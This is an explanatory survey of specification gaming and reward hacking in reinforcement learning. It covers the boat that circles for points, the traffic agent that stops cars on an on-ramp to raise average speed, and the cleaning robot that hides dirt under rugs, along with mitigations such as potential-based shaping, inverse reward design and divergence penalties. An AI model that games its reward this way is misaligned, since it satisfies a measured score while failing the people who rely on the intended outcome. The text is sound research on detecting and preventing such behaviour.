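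Many exploits break no rule. The CoastRunners boat didn't, and neither did Reddy Mack in an 1887 baseball game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020). Just after scoring for Louisville, Mack got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, who was trying to tag another Louisville runner. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering, and Mack had stopped being one when he crossed home plate. The umpire called the other runner out anyway, and baseball later changed the rule.

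People also break rules as part of skilled play. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) accepted that a hockey player is sometimes right to take a penalty to gain an advantage. In Sports Illustrated's *The Highest Accolade Is Silence* (1973), the supervisor of officials for a professional basketball league said that the league intentionally didn't follow its own rules on contact, because fans, coaches and players wouldn't like the game if it did.

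Fred D'Agostino argued in "The Ethos of Games" (1981) that a game also has an ethos, a set of unofficial conventions that determine how people apply its rules. On this view, some forbidden contact is part of professional basketball because participants accept it. Critics object that a widely accepted convention can still be bad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Others have tried to combine the two views. *Formalism Conventionalized* defends Suits's definition by adding an account of how conventions pick out and adapt a game's rules.

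Distinguishing between kinds of games resolves part of the dispute. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, points out that the rules of chess specify every permitted move. An illegal move is therefore void, and we learn nothing about a player's ability from it. In sports such as hockey, many violations instead lead to a penalty, and play continues.

Video games are more like chess in this respect, because the software usually ignores inputs it doesn't allow. An agent can hardly break a rule unless someone has written it down separately from the code. The agent also has no reason to follow an ethos that its reward leaves out, although one first trained to imitate people may pick up some of their conventions. The fact that a learning agent broke no rule is therefore a very weak defence of its exploit.

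### Did the designer foresee it, and would the designer object?

Unforeseen behaviour can be the kind of skill researchers hope for, as with AlphaGo's move 37. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat champions using unusually large bets that weren't then part of top-level play. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon played certain opening rolls more safely than experts recommended. Canaan and colleagues report that later computer analysis confirmed its choice, which is now standard for three of those rolls.

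A designer can also foresee an exploit. OpenAI's researchers knew about the fake crafting tables in Minecraft when they trained a later agent without closing the loophole. If that agent had made a fake table, they wouldn't have been surprised, but the agent still couldn't have used the table to make a pickaxe.

Asking whether the designer would object is closer to the definition of specification gaming, which depends on the intended outcome. The boat's designers would object to the circling, and AlphaGo's designers were delighted with move 37. But people can misjudge behavior they don't understand. The evaluators who watched the robot hand hover in front of the object thought it was making progress, while Go players who saw move 37 thought something had gone wrong. The test works only if the designer knows how the agent got its result, as well as what the result looked like.

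Designers who fully understand a behaviour could still disagree about whether it is skill or failure, because they want different things from the experiment. Box surfing might please a researcher who wants to know whether competition leads agents to invent new uses for objects, but a researcher who wants to train robots to move real boxes would call it a simulator bug.

### Does it work outside the game?

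Another idea is that an exploit is a failure if it stops working in the real task. This fits the Doom agent well, which made fireballs fade away in a learned imitation of the game but couldn't do so in the real game.

Testing whether a skill is useful elsewhere works less well when the game is the real task. Suits (1973) observes that a good golf swing is useless outside golf, and that skill at chess is as different from military strategy as golf is from chopping wood. AlphaGo's Move 37 is also useless away from a Go board, but people don't admire it any less for that.

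Some exploits also transfer well. A soccer player who dives pretends to have been fouled, exploiting what the referee can't see. A player could practise diving in training and use it successfully in a cup final. MacRae nevertheless denies that diving is one of the skills soccer is supposed to reward. Transfer is a useful test when a game or simulator stands in for something else, but somebody first has to specify what it stands in for.

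### Does it remove the challenge?

Suits's theory suggests a better test. He noticed that players accept rules that stop them from reaching a goal in the most efficient way. A golfer could more easily put the ball in the hole by hand, and a runner could finish sooner by cutting across the infield. Players accept these restrictions because there would be no game without them, so Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

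He illustrates this with a conversation between two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and is annoyed by a rule against going through B, which is safe and on the quickest route. Jones is also going to C but wants to keep the rule, because Jones is in a race to reach C without going through B.

An agent trained on reward is in Smith's position. If it gets a reward for reaching C and the software leaves the road through B open, training will favour that road. Human players are usually more like Jones. They are so used to accepting a game's obstacles that a designer can easily forget to specify them.

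On this test, a behaviour is an exploit if it removes the challenge that the game is meant to pose. The circling boat never has to race, and the Q\*bert program that found the scoring bug no longer has to clear levels to gain points. But move 37 answered the problem that Go poses, and Lee Sedol could still reply to it. Baseball is a contest of running, batting, throwing and catching, and Mack's method would have replaced these with wrestling, so the test also explains the umpire's decision in 1887.

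I think this is the most useful of the tests, but speedrunning shows that it is incomplete.

Speedrunners try to finish a game or level as quickly as possible, and some use glitches the designers never intended. In Super Mario World, a glitch that skips part of a level also removes that part's challenge. But Nguyen, in *The right way to play a game*, argues that speedrunning is a different game made from the same software. Someone who wants the experience a friend recommended shouldn't speedrun Super Mario World, but there is nothing wrong with speedrunning.

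Whether a behaviour removes the challenge therefore depends on which game the agent is supposed to be playing. Circling in the lagoon would be excellent play if the goal were to hit as many targets as possible.

### Is superhuman speed specification gaming?

This is also where people disagree about AlphaStar. The argument that its speed was specification gaming goes roughly as follows:

1. DeepMind wanted the matches to show that AlphaStar made better decisions than professionals.
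2. The match conditions let AlphaStar act faster and more precisely in battle than its opponents could.
3. This advantage substantially affected the results.
4. AlphaStar therefore met the literal terms of the task, by winning within the limits, without achieving the intended outcome.

The replays that Korzekwa analysed support the second premise and, less conclusively, the third. The design of StarCraft II also gives the third some support. Its makers balanced the game for human players so that no single strategy would dominate. A reader replying to Korzekwa argues that a big army of Stalkers shouldn't beat a big army of Immortals, but that it can with good enough control. If so, AlphaStar's speed weakened one of the penalties for choosing the wrong army, as well as helping it carry out its decisions. Choosing an army is a large part of the challenge for human players.

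The first premise is the most doubtful. When DeepMind (2019) announced the results, it contrasted AlphaStar with earlier systems that needed simplified rules or "superhuman capabilities", and credited the wins to better decisions. That suggests DeepMind wanted the matches to be evidence of good decisions. But the aim in training was only to produce an agent that wins, and AlphaStar achieved that.

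Haomiao Huang defended AlphaStar in a 2019 article that Canaan and colleagues summarise. With its assumptions spelled out, the defence is:

1. Research on AlphaStar is supposed to produce techniques for complex real-world problems.
2. In real work, we want a system to make the most of its advantages, including speed.
3. It is therefore a good thing that AlphaStar found a strategy that made such full use of its unit control.

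DeepMind had real-world uses in mind. Oriol Vinyals said in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) that many real problems involve complex predictions over very long sequences of data. Fortune listed drug research, weather forecasting and factory management as possible uses. Canaan and colleagues agree that a high action rate could be extremely desirable in work that requires one. But weather forecasting and drug research don't depend on making several decisions a second. For those uses, how well AlphaStar plans matters most, and its speed makes that harder to judge.

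Huang's argument is stronger as a point about strategy. As Irpan notes, AlphaStar seemed to use its control of Stalkers to force early wins, and planning around one's own strengths is good decision-making. But this doesn't show that AlphaStar would have made better decisions than MaNa if both had been equally fast.

A different defence is that StarCraft is a real-time game, so speed is one of the skills it tests. Canaan and colleagues note that nobody calls weightlifting unfair because the strongest lifter wins. But they also point out that human sports often regulate physical differences, for example through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, while treating knowledge and calculation as part of a player's skill. A limit on a program's speed would fit this practice. Peter Stone and colleagues proposed similar limits for soccer between people and robots, including that a robot shouldn't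 run much faster than a person. They wanted to preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, people would agree that they had won at soccer.

Move 37 did not raise this problem, because hand speed has almost nothing to do with Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Canaan and colleagues doubt that a robotic arm would have made the program a better player or the match fairer.

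Whether AlphaStar's speed was a failure therefore depends on which claim people use its wins to support. Speed is a legitimate part of the performance if the claim is that a program can beat professionals at StarCraft under the agreed limits. The fast battles also support the claim that similar methods could control many machines at once. But they weaken the claim that AlphaStar is a better strategist than MaNa, because speed could also explain the wins.

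This could let designers excuse any exploit by making a more modest claim afterwards. The boat's designers, for example, could say that they had built an agent that was outstanding at hitting targets. Designers should therefore settle their claim before seeing the result, and the score should be judged against that claim. Young (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, criticises DeepMind on this ground. Young considers AlphaStar a remarkable achievement and doesn't much mind that the match conditions favoured it, but objects to statements implying that the program had played under human-like restrictions.

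## Why does training find loopholes, and which changes to the reward close them?

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions partly at random, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected. The algorithm doesn't check whether the reward came from the intended skill. If a loophole takes one lucky action and the skill takes a long sequence of correct ones, the agent will usually find the loophole first.

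In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment small enough to count the difference between measured and intended cleaning. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. The robot is supposed to put the dirt in the bin, but its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt.

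Suppose the robot is standing on dirt and chooses its actions at random. One time in six, it covers the dirt straight away. To deliver the dirt to a bin three cells away in a straight line, it must vacuum, make three particular moves, and use the vacuum action again to empty itself. The chance of doing this by the direct route is

(1/6)⁵ = 1 in 7,776.

The robot also receives the reward as soon as the sensor can no longer detect the dirt, so taking the dirt to the bin adds no reward in itself. After training on this reward, the robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

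Finding a loophole early can also keep an agent from finding a better strategy, because many training methods reduce exploration over time. Osei's robot began by acting entirely at random, but over 300 episodes the share of random actions fell to 5 percent. An agent that has settled on a loophole then has few chances to discover a long sequence of actions that might earn more reward.

### When can a designer trust a proxy?

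Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a reward that an agent could hack. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the policies under consideration include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if it scores one policy higher than another while the true reward ranks them the other way around. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when one is better under the true reward.

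One example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. The table compares three policies under two proxies, one that rewards cleaning only the attic and one that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

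The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that also rewards cleaning the bedroom gives those two policies the same score. It never ranks a worse combination of rooms above a better one, so it is unhackable even though it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

But this is only true if the robot always cleans the same rooms. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns 1.8 points of true reward and 0.9 points of proxy reward. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point of each, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy.

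Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true over only the policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so if the proxy scores two different policies equally, a slight change in those frequencies can make it favor the worse one, as it did with the robot. A useful unhackable proxy exists only if designers restrict which policies the agent can have. Such a proxy always exists for a finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently.

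An imperfect reward won't always lead to trouble. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach them. Even harmless pairs count. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, but nobody needs to worry that training on dishes will produce it. Since nearly every practical proxy is hackable, we need experiments to distinguish good proxies from bad ones.

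### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the most systematic early experiments. They chose four environments, wrote a true reward for each, and trained agents on nine deliberately faulty proxies for those rewards. In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens or relaxes social distancing in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and in the fourth, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

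The proxy rewards were wrong in three ways. A misweighted reward includes the right things but gives some too much or too little weight. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. A reward with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

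| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
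| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases their true reward was lower. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

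The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars while slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. To see why this paid, suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting on the ramp. If it merges, all eleven drive at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the ten drive at 30 and the average is

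(10 × 30 + 0) ÷ 11 ≈ 27.3.

The average speed rises, but the person in the waiting car never reaches their destination. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect this.

Other forms of capability had similar effects. On the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had not lowered it. In one traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infections in the COVID environment also tended to reduce the true reward slightly.

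A faulty proxy can also be harmless. When the Riverraid agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, the larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the real game. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

The glucose result is less convincing as a failure, because many patients would gladly pay more for safer treatment. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed the patient wants the lowest expected bill, priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found the safer treatment more expensive. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed these roles in a glucose simulator, making health the true reward and prioritizing the cost of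 insulin in the proxy.

The proxies were plausible choices. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated across each agent's attempts, even for agents whose true reward had fallen. So a designer can't rule out hacking by checking that the two rewards tend to rise together.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One of their measures was how often a detector rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The highest score was 88.9 percent on one task, but every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one other. The tests used only 10 to 23 policies per task.

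Nine deliberately faulty proxies can't show how often ordinary rewards fail, and newer evidence on capability points the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Pan and colleagues trained each network on the faulty reward itself, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested finished models, and a better programmer can more easily write software that works. Some of the gap for weaker models may also come from being bad at combining features. More capability can therefore help an agent both do the intended job and find a way round it, and the balance depends on which the reward favours.

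### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point in a space, and the possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest until it hits a side. The policy can then raise the proxy reward further only by moving along that side, which may lower the reward the designers intended.

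Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose an agent has time for three activities, each either a lap of a course or a round of hitting targets. A lap earns 1 point and a round of targets earns 2, but the designers care only about laps. The agent starts out doing nothing. The steepest way to gain points is to add two rounds of targets for every lap, so training first takes the agent to

1 lap and 2 rounds of targets = 5 points.

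So far the designers are happy, because the agent has gone from no laps to one. But it has now run out of time, and the only way to gain points is to replace laps with targets. Training ends at

0 laps and 3 rounds of targets = 6 points.

A suitable stopping point depends on how far apart the two rewards could be. Karwowski and colleagues measure this by the angle between their directions. If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop training when

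gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy reward.

In the example, the proxy has length √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 and lies about 63 degrees from the true reward, so the threshold is 2. On the first stretch, the agent gains 5 points over a distance of √5, or 2.24 points per unit, which is above the threshold, so training continues. On the second, it would gain 1 point over a distance of √2, or 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the corner and the agent keeps the one lap.

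The designers' best policy, however, was three laps. The rule guarantees that training stops before it could make things worse under any true reward within the assumed angle, so it can stop training before it reaches the best policy. The guarantee also depends completely on that assumption being correct. If the designers had wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been about 0.39, and training would have continued until no laps were left.

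Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on small grids and other artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. Since the rewards were random, the 19.3 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often such drops happen with rewards that people design. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which can be noisy and take a lot of computation in a large game.

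### Bonuses that an agent can't farm

Unlike early stopping, other methods change the reward, and the oldest of them deals with the shaping rewards that designers add to guide an agent. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found in 1998 that these can go wrong. They were training a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. The rider got a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so each circle earned it more reward.

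Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to design a bonus that doesn't have this flaw. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 1, the bonus is just the change in potential. Suppose three places have potentials of 1, 3 and 2, and the agent visits them in turn before returning to the start. Its bonuses are

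(3 − 1) + (2 − 3) + (1 − 2) = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

The potentials cancel on any closed loop, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A bonus that rewarded only progress would have given the agent 2 points on every circuit.

If γ is less than 1, the bonuses around a loop may not cancel exactly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps can still earn a bonus. But over the whole task, the discounted bonuses add the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state, so no policy gains by looping. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy therefore stays the same, and that no other kind of bonus for moving between states can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*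 (2025) explains that in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state.

The guarantee holds even when the original reward is wrong. Adding a potential-based bonus to the points in CoastRunners would have left circling as the best policy. Osei's cleaning robot demonstrated this when it learned to cover the dirt despite a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt and, later, the bin.

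The theorem also applies only to the best policy, which may differ from the one an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in 160 runs to cross a 9 × 9 grid with one gap in a barrier of wall or lava. In 20 runs, the agents got a bonus for moving towards the goal but no deduction for moving away. None learned the task, and they went round in loops in almost every test. The researchers calculated that stepping back and forth between two cells was worth about as much as reaching the goal.

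Potential-based bonuses did better, but the choice of potential mattered. With lava in the way, a potential based on the shortest safe path helped agents learn faster than they did with no bonus, but one based on straight-line distance didn't, because it led them towards the barrier rather than the gap.

The straight-line potential also made agents die more often. During the first 500,000 steps, agents that could see a 7 × 7 area died in 53 percent of episodes with this potential, compared with 23 percent without a bonus. The potential was negative everywhere except in final states, where it had to be zero. Lava is a final state, so halfway across the grid, stepping into it earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but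 the agents took time to learn that.

On the grids with walls, 3 of 10 agents with a 5 × 5 view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents without any bonus learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus this potential gave for standing still. When they changed the potential to remove that bonus, 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause is unknown.

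Some designers now have language models write their rewards, but these rewards don't have the potential-based form unless someone requires it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can make it worthwhile to prolong a task. A single bonus for reaching a milestone avoids this, but it can still change which policy is best.

### Treating the reward as evidence

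Potential-based shaping assumes that the original reward is right, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) allows that it may be wrong in situations its designer didn't have in mind. The agent in that paper treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training environment contains only grass, dirt and targets, so the designer doesn't think to include lava in the reward. If the robot later encounters lava and optimizes the reward exactly as stated, it drives straight through.

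Inverse reward design instead asks which true rewards would have led the designer to write this one. It assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to a probability for each possible true reward. Since there was no lava in training, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could both have written the same reward. The agent should therefore be uncertain about lava, and certain that it should avoid grass.

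Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and assigns equal probability to lava being harmless and to lava losing it 100 points. A route through the lava takes 5 steps and a detour takes 9. The lava route then loses 5 or 105 points, an average of 55, while the detour loses 9, so the agent takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the agent even more cautious by having it plan with special attention to the bad possibilities. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists several ways to do this, including choosing the plan with the best worst case.

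The method also helps with one kind of reward hacking. In another test, two sensors that always agreed in training gave different readings in some new cells, where one detected grass and the other a target. An agent that took the reward literally went to these cells, while the cautious agent went to a target that both sensors detected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the method did substantially better than taking the reward literally, although they tested it on small grids.

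Inverse reward design would probably not have fixed the boat race. It assumes that the stated reward produces the intended behavior in the environment the designer wrote it for, and in CoastRunners that environment already contained the lagoon. The agent would have taken the high reward for circling there as evidence that the designer wanted it to circle. An exact calculation is difficult because it requires working out how an agent would behave under every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. The method also makes agents cautious, so they will avoid unfamiliar things even when those things are harmless or useful.

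### Staying close to known behaviour

Skalse and colleagues' definition makes almost every proxy hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that matches what people usually mean by reward hacking, so they compare the agent with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on that proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

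In the highway example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers because they rarely stop on an on-ramp and stay there. The agent raised the average speed by stopping there, so the correlation no longer held.

This suggests penalising the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation, and let χ² (chi-squared) measure how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from that of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

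gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The result applies if the agent never does anything that the reference policy would never do.

Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6. An agent that gains 1.5 on the proxy with χ² = 4 has a true gain of at least

(1.5 − 0.6 × 2) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.4.

An agent that departs further, with χ² = 25, might gain 2.5 on the proxy. Its guaranteed gain is

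(2.5 − 0.6 × 5) ÷ 0.8 ≈ −0.6,

so it could be worse than the reference policy despite its better score. A χ² of about 25 isn't exotic. An agent reaches it by spending half its time on something the reference policy does 1 percent of the time.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty when they train on human preferences, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions and can miss a large change in outcomes. In the glucose environment, a policy can usually give slightly less insulin than the reference, so that each dose is almost the same, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the agent reaches each situation, and they estimate these differences with a second neural network.

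The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher (less negative) values are better. The penalty on actions is the kind commonly used, and the last column shows results for agents trained directly on the true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | True reward |
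|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every setting, and far worse in traffic and glucose, while training with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy in all of them. For a language model that gives a single response, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions, so the small gain in the language-model row comes from using χ² instead of the usual measure.

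These results are strong, but they show each method at its best. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and report the one that gave the highest true reward, which a designer without access to the true reward couldn't do. Their theory recommends a strength, but it depends on the correlation, which the designer would have to estimate. In the pandemic environment, the trained agents also missed most of the possible improvement.

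The result also depends on the reference policy, because a poor one gives the agent little to build on. Any penalty for unusual behaviour also discourages good surprises as well as bad ones. If AlphaGo's reference policy had been a model of human play, the penalty would have discouraged move 37.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy reward, and proves that the best policy under the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The guarantee is useful, but it is weak if the reference policy is bad at the task.

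### Putting a price on the exploit

Designers who already know about an exploit can forbid it. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. A common approximation subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward:

training reward = proxy reward − λ × cost.

Osei used this to fix the cleaning robot's reward, with λ = 2. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, was 1 whenever the robot covered dirt, and 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a patch now gained 1 point from the sensor but lost 2 to the penalty.

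The cost fits this environment exactly. By the end of an episode, every patch that no longer looks dirty is under a rug, in the bin or still inside the robot. The sensor pays 1 point in each case. Delivery also counts as 1 point of true reward, and the other two outcomes each count as 1 point of cost. So over any episode,

proxy reward = true reward + cost.

The robot trained with the penalty picked up three patches and covered none. It delivered two and was still carrying the third when time ran out.

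The equation also implies that if the software ended the episode before the cost could exceed K, the true reward would always be at least the proxy reward minus K. Osei proves this but did not train a robot with such a strict limit. The bound alone wouldn't make the robot useful, because a robot that does nothing satisfies it with a proxy reward of zero.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The repaired robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the original's. The penalty removed the advantage of covering dirt, but the robot apparently still needed help to find the long route to the bin. Osei also used only one arrangement of dirt and bin, so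 the robot may have learned just that layout.

A real cleaning robot would have many more ways to hide dirt, such as pushing it behind a sofa or blocking the sensor, and a constraint that covers only rugs would prevent neither. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general, arguing that designers who struggled to write a complete reward now have to write a complete set of constraints. Osei's robot had only six actions, so writing a complete set was feasible.

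## Do human-like limits on speed and input make a contest fair?

DeepMind already rewarded AlphaStar for winning, so a better reward wouldn't have settled the argument about it, which concerned the match conditions. The usual remedy is to restrict what a program can see and how fast it can act. Each restriction removes only part of the program's mechanical advantage, and some make the game harder for the program than for a person.

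### How the limits work

Reaction delay is simple to add. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) put an agent's actions in a fixed-length queue. Each new action joins the back, and the game carries out the one at the front. With a queue of six actions, the game carries out each action six steps after the agent chose it.

The delay in milliseconds also depends on how often the agent acts. If it acts every *f* frames and the queue holds *d* actions, the average delay in frames is

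*d* × *f* + (*f* − 1) ÷ 2.

One agent acted on every second frame and had a queue of seven actions, which gave it a delay of 14.5 frames, or about 242 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

It is unclear which reaction delay counts as human. Firoiu and colleagues give 250 milliseconds as the average for a visual cue and treat 200 as the shortest plausible figure. Reaction times vary between people and improve with practice. People also react somewhat faster to sounds, and professional players of Super Smash Bros. Melee sometimes listen for cues instead of watching for them.

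The software caps an agent's action rate by counting its recent actions and ignoring any above the limit, as it did with AlphaStar. A delay can't replace a cap, because an agent that acts on every second frame takes 1,800 actions a minute however long the delay is. Top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

Noise makes a program less precise. Suppose a target extends 10 pixels to either side of its centre, and the software adds a normally distributed sideways error to every shot. A perfectly aimed shot hits 68 percent of the time if the standard deviation of the error is 10 pixels, and 38 percent of the time if it is 20. Without noise, even a very slow program could hit with every shot.

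Two other limits affect what the agent sees. A camera restriction hides the details of anything outside the current view, so the agent has to use an action to look elsewhere. An agent that plays from pixels gets only the image on the screen, and has to recognise the objects and read any numbers in it. It can still act at superhuman speed once it has done so.

Designers also have to decide whether to apply a limit during training. If they slow an agent only for the match, it plays with a policy it learned when it could act faster. A poor result might then reflect the sudden change as well as the loss of its speed advantage.

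### Sticky actions

Atari games in the standard research software used to be deterministic, so the same button presses from the same starting point always produced the same game. A program could find a sequence that scored well and replay it without using any input from the screen.

Marlos Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018) to prevent this. On each frame there is a fixed chance, usually one in four, that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Suppose a memorised sequence needs 20 changes of action, each on an exact frame. The chance that all 20 happen on time is

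0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 percent.

An agent that watches the game can notice that a jump came late and adjust, but a recording can't.

Canaan and colleagues point out that sticky actions were meant to defeat memorised sequences, not to imitate people. They add that sticky actions also prevent inhuman reaction speeds, but the delays are too short for that. Each frame has a 1/4 chance of repeating the previous action, so an agent that keeps requesting a new action waits an average of a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. The chance of waiting at least 12 frames, the shortest plausible human reaction time, is (1/4)¹², or about 1 in 17 million. An agent tested with sticky actions can therefore still react much faster than any person.

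### How much skill survives a delay?

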